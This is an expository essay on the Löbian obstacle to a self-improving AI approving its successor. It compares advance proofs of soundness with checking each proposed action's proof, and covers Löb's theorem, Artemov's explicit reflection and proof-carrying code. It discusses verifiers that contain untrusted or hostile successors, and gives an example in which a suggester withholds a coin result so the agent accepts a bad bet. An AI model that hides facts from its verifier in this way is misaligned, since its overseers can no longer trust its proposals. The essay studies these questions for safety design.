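# Checking a successor AI's proofs one at a time instead of trusting its reasoning as a whole

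## Why a reasoner cannot vouch for all its own proofs

An AI system that can write software can in principle write its own replacement or rewrite itself. Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind interviewed in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), suggests thinking of this as involving two agents, a parent and the child or successor it becomes, even when there is only one machine. The parent's effects on the world then include everything its descendants do.

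A cautious parent would like to establish that its successor will behave well before running it. Mathematical proof is the most demanding way to establish this, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, studied parents that act only on what they can prove in a formal theory. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such a parent can prove. Roughly, no theory of the relevant kind proves that everything it proves is true, so the parent seems unable to approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as the parent does. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

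Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters. A simple program can check any particular proof without a guarantee about proofs in general, and such checking may be all that a parent AI or a human designer needs. Judging whether it is enough requires knowing exactly what Löb's theorem rules out.

### Theories, proofs and checkers

A theory, T for short, is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, meets this condition. PA has a few axioms about zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, plus infinitely many more, one instance of mathematical induction for each formula. An algorithm can still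 identify all of these axioms, because recognising an instance of induction is a mechanical task.

A proof in T is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof checker is a program that takes a text p and a sentence φ and checks line by line whether p is a proof of φ. It always finishes, and its result doesn't depend on where the text came from.

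Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so a theory about numbers can also express facts about proofs. The formula Proof(p, φ) means that p is a proof of φ. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* explains that, for any particular p and φ, T proves Proof(p, φ) if p is a proof of φ, and proves the negation of Proof(p, φ) if it is not.

The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is some p such that Proof(p, φ)", without specifying p. One can search through all texts in order, and if a proof exists, the search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search runs forever, and no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a proof exists.

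A theory can prove every instance of a claim without proving the claim itself. If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, then no text is a proof of the false sentence 0 = 1. T can prove this for each text separately. It proves that text number 1 is not such a proof, that text number 2 is not, and so on. Yet T does not prove the single sentence "no text is a proof of 0 = 1". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses the same example to make this point.

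### Löb's theorem

People who use PA believe its theorems. It is natural to want to write that belief down inside PA, as the soundness schema:

□φ → φ

This pattern has one instance, "if φ is provable, then φ is true", for each sentence φ. For PA, every instance is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance only when T already proves φ. The instance then adds nothing, because any statement implies a sentence that T has already proved.

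Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. One direction of that equivalence is an instance of the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem Henkin's sentence is always provable.

The derivation needs three facts about □, which Löb isolated. First, if T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can verify the proof line by line. Second, T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. Third, T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside T. The derivation also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma: for any property of sentences that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property.

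Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).
2. Taking the left-to-right half of this and applying the first fact, T proves □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. By the second fact, T proves □L → □(□L → φ).
4. By the second fact again, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
5. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves □L → □φ.
7. From step 6 and the supposition, T proves □L → φ.
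8. That is the right-hand side of step 1, so T proves L.
9. By the first fact, T proves □L.
10. From steps 7 and 9, T proves φ.

The supposition enters only at step 7. Everything before it holds for any φ whatever, true or false.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", meaning that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, then T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

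The theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but another theory may still conclusively prove that T is consistent. The theory T+1, which consists of T's axioms plus the soundness schema for T, does so in a line or two. Proving T+1 sound requires T+2, which adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. Adding a theory's own soundness schema to its axioms does not end this sequence. The diagonal lemma makes such a theory easy to define, but it is inconsistent and therefore proves everything.

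The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Logics of knowledge and belief often have an axiom close to the soundness schema, such as "if the agent knows A, then A is true". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the most popular axiom schemes in that field have the same problem once agents can reason about sentences of the form φ ↔ (Bφ → ψ), where B means "the agent believes". This is the sentence L of step 1 with belief in place of provability. The paper proposes two relaxed axiom schemes as a remedy.

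### A parent that reads its successor's code

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied the theorem to AI. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors of its own design. In the paper, a parent AI has a goal G and is considering a successor that shares it. The successor may perform an action b only after it has proved, in T, that if it does b, then G is achieved. Doing nothing counts as harmless.

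The parent can get half of what it wants by reading code. The program text shows that the successor's motors move only once a valid proof is in hand, so the parent can prove, for every action b:

if the successor does b, then □(if the successor does b, then G)

What the parent needs before it switches the successor on is this:

if the successor does b, then G

The two lines differ by a box, which the soundness schema would remove. If both agents use T, then by Löb's theorem the parent can have the instance it needs only if T already proves "if the successor does b, then G". The parent would need T to prove this for every action the successor could take, including the bad ones that the proof requirement is meant to exclude.

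Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not let the parent work out in advance which action the successor will choose and check only that one, because a successor whose every move the parent can foresee is hardly an improvement on the parent. They call this restriction the Vingean principle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, keep it as a condition on any satisfying result. The parent has to base its trust on more abstract reasoning about the successor's properties.

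*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) restates the model in a form closer to engineering. The agent has a default action, called the fallback, which might be to do nothing. A capable but not fully trusted component, the suggester, can propose a different action, but must attach a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

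Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it either takes the fallback or takes an action that T proves to be no worse. But the agent cannot repeat this argument about a successor of the same design. From the successor's source code, it can prove that, whatever the successor observes, the successor will either take its fallback or take an action that T proves to be no worse. The first case is trivial, but the second requires T to prove that any action it proves to be no worse really is no worse. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves that every possible action, after every possible observation, is at least as good as the fallback. The fallback would then be the worst policy available, and nobody would design an agent with such a fallback.

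The same argument applies to an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it has a proof that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares treat carrying on as a rewrite into an identical copy. The machine then cannot prove the consistency of any replacement that uses its own theory. It also cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case its future self might find a bogus proof that licenses the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than waiting.

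As Fallenstein and Soares concede, no real agent will reason about the physical world by formal proof alone. They reply that formal logic suits source code, even if it does not suit the weather, and that similar trouble appears without formal proofs. Their example is the procrastination paradox. An agent wants to press a certain button and does not care when. At each moment it can press, or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press or have found a good argument that a press is still coming. Either way the press happens, so waiting is fine. The same argument works at every later moment, so the agent never presses. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot prove the soundness claim on which the argument for waiting depends, so if pressing is its fallback, it presses. This limit on what the agent can prove prevents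 endless waiting, and any way around the limit has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

Probabilistic reasoning may offer a way around the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch results in which agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. These sketches rest on strong assumptions, one of which they call "bold and unjustifiable". Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the obstacle, but it proved vulnerable to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

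### Why the chain of successors seems to run out

The parent's argument does go through if the parent uses a stronger theory than the successor. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the soundness schema for the one before. (Fallenstein and Soares use a version of the schema that covers statements about all numbers n at once.) A parent that uses T7 can prove that the theorems of T6 are true, so it can approve a successor that uses T6, which can in turn approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the chain reaches T0, and the argument can't be repeated.

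Starting higher only delays the point at which the levels run out. A reasoner can even start from a theory that contains the soundness schemas of all the finite levels, but its successor must then use some particular finite level, and each later successor must use a lower one. Starting at a larger infinite ordinal does not help, since no sequence of ordinals descends forever.

Each step down also makes the successor mathematically weaker. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that grows new ones after every cut, and every strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for hydras of any one fixed height, but not for all heights together. PA+1, with the stronger version of the schema, proves it for all heights, so a successor that steps down from PA+1 to PA loses a theorem that its parent could prove.

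Some constructions partly avoid the apparent choice between refusing to build an equal and accepting a line of ever weaker descendants. The 2013 paper itself contains two constructions of endless chains in which, according to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. When one of them is built on PA, however, its theories prove that standard set theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each theory proves the next one sound for a restricted class of sentences, those claiming that some computable property holds at every stage, for instance that up to any given time the AI has not destroyed the world. Even with that result, Fallenstein and Soares regarded a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

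All these constructions try to meet the original goal of letting the parent give another agent general permission to act. Weaver notes that this is harder than approving one particular action, and that the problem is much easier to solve if the second agent may only think and not act.

### The reply

The reply goes further and drops the general claim altogether. The successor may reason in any way and in any theory, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof in T that the action meets the specification. A fixed checker reads the proof. If the checker accepts it, the action goes ahead, and if not, the fallback runs. The system infers a particular sentence φ only from a particular text p that has been checked as a proof of φ. It never asserts that everything T proves is true. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives a current version of the idea for programs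 that modify themselves. Every modification must carry a proof that a small trusted checker accepts, and the proposer can be an untrusted language model. In one of the paper's examples, the program is an interpreter, and any change must preserve its existing behaviour. The checker accepted a change that gave a meaning to applying one number to others, so that (2 3 4) now evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) is still 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numeric result, for which no such proof exists.

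## The case that checking each proof is enough

The procedure just described, per-action checking, takes some preparation. Before the successor runs, its designers choose the theory T, write the specification and install the checker. The specification is a sentence with a gap for the action, for instance "if the system does ___, its payoff is at least that of the fallback". The designers also have to make sure that the successor has no other way to act on the world and cannot alter the checker or the specification. After that, every action goes through the same cycle:

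1. The successor chooses an action b and submits it together with a text p.
2. The system puts b into the gap in the specification, which gives a particular sentence φ.
3. The checker goes through p line by line to see whether p is a proof of φ in T.
4. If it is, the system does b. If it isn't, the system does the fallback.

The system, not the successor, needs to write φ. If the successor could choose the sentence as well as the proof, it could submit any action with a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

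The cycle satisfies the Vingean principle because the designers never have to predict which actions the successor will propose or how it will find its proofs.

### An example with two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains a toy problem small enough to follow through the whole cycle. An agent can write whole numbers into two registers. It earns 20 points if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses 1,000 points if it writes any other pair. The natural fallback is to leave the registers alone, and the specification for a pair a, b is a + b = 8 and a × b = 12.

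Suppose the successor offers 2 and 6. Its proof has two lines:

2 + 6 = 8

2 × 6 = 12

Each line abbreviates a short calculation. The axioms of PA reduce 2 + 6 to the number after 2 + 5, then 2 + 5 to the number after 2 + 4, and so on down to 2 + 0, which is 2. A checker can verify these steps without knowing how the successor found the pair, whether by solving the equation x² − 8x + 12 = 0, trying every pair in turn or guessing. Once the checker accepts the proof, the system writes 2 and 6 and earns 20 points.

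Now suppose the successor offers 3 and 5. The sum is right, but the product is 15, and PA proves that 15 is not 12. If PA is consistent, 3 × 5 = 12 has no proof in PA, so the successor can't get this pair accepted however clever it is. The system leaves the registers alone and scores 0 instead of −1,000. The system also leaves the registers alone if the successor offers 2 and 6 with an invalid proof. It then misses 20 points it could have had, but it never risks losing 1,000.

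Löb's theorem is an obstacle to advance approval even in this tiny problem. From the successor's code, a parent can tell that the successor will write 3 and 5 only if it has a proof in PA that 3 × 5 = 12. To rule out that answer, the parent would have to prove that no such proof exists. Since PA refutes 3 × 5 = 12, that amounts to proving that PA is consistent. So a parent that reasons in PA, and knows only the successor's rule for acting, cannot prove that the successor will never act on a false multiplication. The checker has an easier job because it only has to find the fault in the text it has received, not show that no text proves 3 × 5 = 12.

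### Explicit reflection

Acting on φ because a checker has accepted p looks like an appeal to the soundness schema, and a sceptic may suspect that the Löbian obstacle is still there in disguise. But the step relies on a weaker principle, explicit reflection:

Proof(p, φ) → φ

Here p is a particular text, written out in full, and φ is a particular sentence. In *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (1999), the logician Sergei Artemov shows that T proves this implication for every choice of p and φ. There are two cases.

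Suppose p is a proof of φ in T. Then T proves φ, so T also proves every implication that ends in φ, including "if p is a proof of φ in T, then φ".

Suppose instead that p is not a proof of φ. The checker rejects p after finitely many steps, and T can reproduce that calculation, so T proves that Proof(p, φ) is false. Any implication with a false premise holds, so T proves the implication in this case too.

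Running the checker on p shows which case applies, so the lemma gives an algorithm that takes p and φ and writes out a proof of the implication. The lemma needs only a mechanical test for proofs and enough arithmetic in T to reproduce that test. It does not assume that T is sound or even consistent.

Löb's theorem applies again as soon as "for every p" moves inside the sentence:

for every p, (Proof(p, φ) → φ)

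Since p does not occur in φ, this is logically equivalent to

(there is some p such that Proof(p, φ)) → φ

which is □φ → φ, an instance of the soundness schema. T proves it only if T proves φ. When φ is unprovable, T still proves the implication for each text separately, but not the one sentence that covers them all.

The two-case argument fails for this sentence because it begins by running the checker, and nobody can run a checker on a variable. One can still reason inside T that p either is or is not a proof of φ. The second case is trivial, but the first requires deriving φ from "p is a proof of φ" without an actual proof to examine, which is the step in question.

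*On Two Models of Provability* (Artemov, 2007) explains the failure using non-standard numbers. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but they are also true of larger structures with extra elements greater than every ordinary number. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula Proof(x, 0 = 1), though it does not code any text that one could write down. PA's axioms do not rule these elements out, so PA cannot prove that nothing satisfies the formula. A checker will never receive such an element, because a successor can only submit finite texts.

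The lemma is reassuring, but submitting and checking proofs does not require it. Once the checker has accepted p, p is itself a proof of φ in T. Artemov grants that explicit reflection gives no new information about a verification system that cannot extend itself. It becomes useful when a system reasons about its own proofs, or when somebody wants to improve the checker.

A successor that submits thousands of proofs will try to shorten them by adding new inference rules. One way to justify a rule is to prove in T that its conclusion is provable whenever its premises are. But adding rules on that basis also requires assuming that whatever T proves to be provable really is provable, and T cannot prove this about itself. A stronger theory can, but the same question then arises for that theory, as it did for T+1. Artemov calls the resulting series of theories a "reflection tower" and shows that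 no computer could list all the theorems of the natural theory for verifying the whole tower.

Artemov instead requires a program that converts any proof of the premises into a proof of the conclusion, together with a proof in T that the program always succeeds. Anyone can then expand a proof that uses the new rule into a longer proof that doesn't. The checker gains a shortcut without anyone having to believe anything new.

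### The Logic of Proofs

Gödel encountered the difference between "provable" and "proved by this text" when he proposed a logic of provability in 1933. The logic, now called S4, has □F → F among its axioms. He noticed that □ could not then mean "provable in T", because T would have to prove its own consistency. In a 1938 lecture in Vienna, he suggested using statements of the form "t is a proof of F" instead. The lecture was not published until 1995, and by then Artemov had independently developed such a system, the Logic of Proofs.

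In this system the formula t:F means that t is a proof of F. Besides ordinary propositional logic, it has these axioms:

- t:F → F
- s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)
- t:F → !t:(t:F)
- s:F → (s+t):F, and t:F → (s+t):F

The top line is explicit reflection. The term s·t stands for the proof that results from applying s to t, !t for a verification that t proves F, and s+t for a combination that proves whatever either s or t proves. Artemov showed that the system's theorems are exactly the formulas that PA proves under every reading of the terms as actual proofs. He also showed that every theorem of S4 becomes a theorem of the Logic of Proofs when suitable terms replace its boxes. Gödel's axiom is therefore acceptable, provided that each box stands for a specific proof.

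Adding t:F → F is harmless, which may seem surprising because the axioms for s·t and !t are explicit versions of two of the facts about □ that lead to Löb's theorem. Going through Löb's derivation with explicit proofs shows why. Fix a text t, and let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to t:L → φ. If t were a proof of L, combining t with a verification of t would give a longer proof, u, of φ. So T proves t:L → u:φ. By explicit reflection, T also proves u:φ → φ, and therefore t:L → φ. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.

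In the original derivation, we would now derive □L in T, and from that φ. With explicit proofs, we instead have a new proof q of L, but the implication t:L → φ is about t. If φ is unprovable, q cannot be the same text as t, so the argument cannot continue to φ. Löb's derivation works only because □ does not distinguish one proof from another.

### Can a theory vouch for all its derivations, one by one?

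Artemov has since used explicit proofs to support a bolder claim. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, starts from the mathematician David Hilbert's view of a theory's consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D is free of contradictions. On this view, a consistency proof consists of an operation that takes any D and produces a proof that D is free of contradictions, together with a proof that the operation always works. Artemov calls this pair a selector proof and constructs one for PA's consistency inside PA.

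The operation first finds a limit on the logical complexity of the sentences in D. No formula of PA defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that level. With the formula for a level that covers D, PA can prove line by line that every sentence in D is true in this restricted sense. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, D cannot end in 0 = 1. PA also proves that the operation succeeds for every D.

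In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) concludes that formal systems face no intrinsic logical barrier to verifying their own actual derivations, and that the remaining difficulties of safe AI lie in engineering, alignment and formal verification. On his account, Gödel's theorem still holds, but it concerns a stronger sentence than people need, because that sentence also covers non-standard elements.

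The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion than this. A selector proof shows that for every derivation D there is a proof in T that D is free of contradictions. As Artemov says explicitly, it does not give a proof in T of the single sentence that all derivations are free of contradictions. There is also a much easier way to get a result of the same form, which Nik Weaver describes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. If a text g is not a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation in T confirms this. If g is such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g is not a proof of 0 = 1. So for every g, T proves that g is not a proof of 0 = 1, but this argument gives no reason to think that T is consistent.

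Artemov discusses essentially the same trick and calls it pathological. The genuine selector proof differs because it rests on a sound informal argument, and Artemov accepts that recognising this takes judgement beyond formal syntax. He thinks the same judgement is needed to say that Gödel's formula expresses consistency. That seems fair as a point about logic, but it doesn't much help a machine that has only the formal result.

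PA also cannot give a selector proof of consistency for any theory that includes PA together with the usual sentence stating PA's consistency. So a parent that uses PA could not prove, even in Artemov's sense, the consistency of a successor that uses PA+1. Per-action checking doesn't require such a proof, so the successor can reason in PA+1 as long as the proof it submits for each action is in PA.

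### Stronger, unreliable or hostile successors

If each proof is checked, nobody has to prove the successor's theory sound, which removes the pressure to build ever weaker successors. The successor can use set theory with strong extra axioms, or no particular theory, to decide what to do and to guide its search for a proof.

A successor that reasons in a stronger theory than PA can still use much of that extra strength to guide a long series of actions, each with a proof that PA accepts. In the hydra game, for example, the successor may know that the player wins against every hydra, which PA cannot prove. If the specification concerns one particular hydra, the successor can submit a proof in PA for that hydra, though the proof may be very long. Artemov counts the hydra theorem among those for which PA can verify a uniform method of producing a proof for each case.

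An unreliable successor does not make accepted proofs any less valid. It may misremember a lemma or reason from contradictory assumptions. If the mistake gets into the submitted proof, some line will be neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, and the checker will reject the proof. If the mistake affects only the search, the successor may waste time or miss a good action, but any proof the checker accepts will still be valid. If a random text generator replaced the successor, the system would take its fallback action nearly every time.

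A successor's bad motives do not make an invalid proof valid. Flattery, fatigue or a deliberate omission may lead a human reviewer to accept a persuasive argument for an action, but a checker only compares strings of symbols. The designers therefore do not have to find out what the successor wants. They do have to be right to trust T and the checker, and they have to put everything they care about in the specification, because a hostile successor can still choose whichever action suits it best among those that meet the specification.

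### Weaver's assistant

Weaver's paper treats almost the same arrangement as paradoxical. A machine M builds an assistant, M′, to look for proofs in the theory that M uses. M is allowed to perform a certain action once it has established a sentence A. M′ then reports that it has proved A. M knows how M′ works and knows that the report is correct, but it has learned only that A is provable (□A), and without the soundness schema it cannot conclude A. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line.

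In the MIRI interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver illustrates this with a builder who wants to be sure that a spaceship won't blow up. The builder writes a program to fill in the tedious details of a safety proof, and the program reports success. The builder now knows that there is a proof that the ship won't blow up, but still doesn't know that the ship won't blow up, and must go through the whole proof by hand. Weaver calls this check "a complete waste of time" because the builder has already proved that the program works correctly and so knows how the check will turn out.

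A defender of per-action checking can accept the story but draw a different conclusion. The check is redundant only because the builder has verified the program. A parent considering whether to run a cleverer successor has rarely done that. It may not know whether the successor's reports are accurate, in which case it learns something from the check. If the parent has verified the successor, the Löbian obstacle only makes it repeat some work.

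Weaver would prefer to avoid the repeated work by changing the rule for acting. The designers could program M so that a proof of □A permits whatever a proof of A permits. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because M still couldn't infer A from □A. The new rule solves the spaceship problem, but in other cases M may be able to prove only that A is either true or provable. The action should be fine either way, but the rule doesn't permit it because M has proved neither A nor □A.

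For such cases Weaver adds a predicate meaning "assertible", roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because it does not prove that whatever is assertible is true. The designers allow M to act when A is assertible, so M can now act in the either-or case as well. Under per-action checking, M would have no proof of A to submit in that case, and the fallback would run. But Weaver's solution requires the designers to accept assertibility as a good enough reason to act, whereas a checked proof of A meets the original standard.

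Weaver regards a successor that may think but not act, such as a theorem-proving assistant like M′, as the easier case. He notes that for a machine that modifies itself, this limit could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

The restriction still leaves a lot of room for self-improvement. The protected parts would be the checker, the specification and the code that connects them to the machine's motors. The machine could change the code that searches for actions and proofs any number of times without proving anything about the changes, because this code can only produce texts for the checker to read. The machine could therefore become far better at finding good actions without anyone having to approve the improvement.

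### Weak checkers and strong provers

The repeated work matters less if each check is quick. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro centre their case for using mathematical proof to control AI on the ease of checking. They point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, while checking one is fast and simple. Their example is Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs. Its verifier can be written in about 300 lines of Python and can check any proof in ZFC in time proportional to the proof's length.

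This asymmetry lets a weak system supervise a strong one. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, known as proof-carrying code, but would not let it write the checker. People would need to understand only the specification and the few hundred lines of the checker, not the AI, the program or the proof. An operating system could also record which proofs it had accepted, so that it would not have to check them every time.

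They do not think this has to wait until somebody can formalise "don't harm humans". It is fairly easy to write a specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and they expect such requirements to improve safety greatly.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They argue that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

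For a finite machine that the theory describes completely, this is correct in principle, because one could list every state the machine can reach and inspect each one. But 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A shorter proof may or may not exist, and failing to find one is poor evidence of a flaw. The case for per-action checking requires that accepted actions have valid proofs. It does not depend on the stronger claim, since it can allow that many actions without proofs are safe.

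Tegmark and Omohundro's most distinctive proposal is to build checkers into the equipment that an AI needs in order to do harm. A DNA synthesiser would not run, and a drone would not take off, without a proof that the job was safe, and a graphics processor would not execute uncertified code. They call this kind of secure hardware a "provable contract". In the cycle described so far, the checker sits between a successor and its own motors, which protects nobody from an AI whose makers left the checker out. A checker in the equipment needs no information about who built the AI or whether the AI is one successor in a long line.

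## The case that delegation remains unsolved

Per-action checking determines whether an action should go ahead once a successor has proposed it. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Soares were working on the earlier decision of whether a parent should switch the successor on, before it has proposed anything.

Requiring a proof checker doesn't help the parent decide whether to delegate, because the 2013 model already includes one. The parent in that model knows that the successor will act only on valid proofs, but it has no proof that the successor's actions will achieve the goal.

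When the successor later proposes to write 2 and 6 into two registers, the checker has one action, one proof text and one sentence to check. But the parent must decide whether to switch the successor on before the actions and their proofs exist, so its decision is an advance approval. The only information available then is that some valid proof will accompany each action. Explicit reflection covers each particular text, but to cover any text that might turn up, the parent would need the soundness schema.

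Switching on a successor is itself an action, so a parent that must prove its actions acceptable has to prove this one acceptable too, even if it will check everything the successor proposes. Designers can exempt this action from the rule if the successor only thinks and sends texts to an existing checker. But if the successor has motors and its own checker, switching it on can have any consequence that its checker might let through. The parent then has to prove something about every proof that checker might ever accept, which brings back the soundness schema.

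### Vinge's principle

According to the Vingean principle, or Vinge's principle, the parent generally can't work out in advance what the successor will do, so it has to reason about unknown actions. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than they are.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as an example. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want a machine to play better than they can must therefore give up being able to predict its moves unaided. As the program improves, its moves become harder for them to predict, but they grow more confident that it will win.

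Deep Blue's programmers approved it in advance. They looked at how it searched through possible continuations and concluded that it was searching competently for wins. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses its title term for this sort of reasoning, in which one judges a thinking system without being able to predict its exact outputs. An agent can also reason this way about its own future thoughts. A chess player who considers thinking for another minute doesn't know what those thoughts will be, but has to expect them to be aimed at winning. In the formal models, the principle restricts how the parent may refer to the successor's actions, which appear only inside phrases such as "for every action b".

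A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper and so predict every move. The reader accepts that this would take too long to be feasible and suggests that the principle holds only under time constraints. That seems right, and it explains why the principle is no objection to per-action checking, in which a parent with enough time lets the successor compute and inspects the output before anything happens. The principle matters when the parent has to decide before there is any output to inspect.

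Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare two military systems. Existing verification techniques could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general running a whole war would be a different problem, because a general has far more autonomy and more opportunities to come up with unexpected strategies. They point out that some standard tools assume this difficulty away. In backward induction, for instance, a planner works from the last decision back to the first, so the parent would have to work out the successor's choices for it. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, criticises expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, for the same reason.

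Deep Blue's programmers had no formal proof that it was trying to win, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that a parent AI should need one because the stakes are much higher when a system is building something smarter than itself. They add that people already turn to formal logic when they want extreme reliability, as with autopilot software. MIRI defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. This is a good reason to study the problem with proofs, but a weaker reason to expect that real systems will run into the Löbian obstacle in this form.

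### The suggester and the verifier

The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe already has separate parts for clever reasoning and checking, called the suggester and the verifier. The division follows the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial, while the verifier and a harmless fallback keep it from being destructive.

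The model of Fallenstein and Soares also checks each action, but it defines an action as both what the agent does to the outside world and what program it will run afterwards. Moving a robot arm and rewriting the verifier are both actions, and even leaving the code unchanged is a choice about which program runs next. The agent therefore needs a proof that covers the behaviour of its future self. The model respects Vinge's principle because the agent can reason from a definition of expected utility without calculating it for any particular future action.

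The argument for approving a successor does not depend on the successor's suggester, so a parent that could approve one successor of this design could also approve the same successor with any other suggester.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noticed that an untrusted suggester becomes more dangerous once actions depend on probabilities. Suppose the agent accepts any bet with an expected payoff of at least $20, and someone offers it a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The expected payoff is $30, so the agent accepts. But if the suggester has seen the coin land tails and doesn't tell the agent, the agent accepts a bet worth $10 even though it calculated correctly from what it knew. Withholding a fact can only make an agent miss a good action in ordinary logic, where further facts never invalidate a proof, but with probabilities it can make the agent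 accept a bad one. Their 2013 paper avoids this by requiring the agent to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which rules out most situations where probabilities would be useful.

### What the parent has to prove

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives conditions under which one suggester-verifier agent can approve another. A causal graph is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An agent is a node that receives an observation and influences the nodes its arrows point to. It builds a successor by making one of those nodes behave like an agent.

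Let T be the theory that the parent's verifier uses and T′ the theory that the successor's verifier uses. The parent can approve the successor if T proves all of the following:

1. Whatever the successor observes, it takes either its own fallback or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good as that fallback.
2. If the parent builds the successor and the successor then simply takes its fallback, the expected result is at least as good as if the parent takes its own fallback now.
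3. For every formula φ(n) and every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true.
4. The parent's action will certainly install this successor and not some other program.

The proof that building the successor is acceptable is then short. The value of building it is the average value of what it does, taken over everything it might observe (condition 4). For each observation, the successor takes either its fallback or an action that T′ proves to be no worse (condition 1), and any action that T′ proves to be no worse really is no worse (condition 3). The average is therefore at least what the successor's fallback would achieve, which is at least what the parent's own fallback would achieve (condition 2).

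Condition 1 is usually easy, because the parent can read the successor's code. The successor can be any program that T proves behaves as the condition requires, not just a copy of the parent. Conditions 2 and 4 concern the environment, and Soares sketches how they could be provable in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build other robots.

In a realistic environment, the parent can never be certain that an installation will succeed, because cosmic rays, hardware failures or other agents may interfere. Soares therefore drops condition 4 and strengthens condition 2 so that the comparison includes the chance of failure. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 10, and installation has a 1% chance of failing and leaving a result worth 0. The parent can still approve the successor if the successor's fallback is worth at least 10/0.99, or about 10.1, when installation succeeds.

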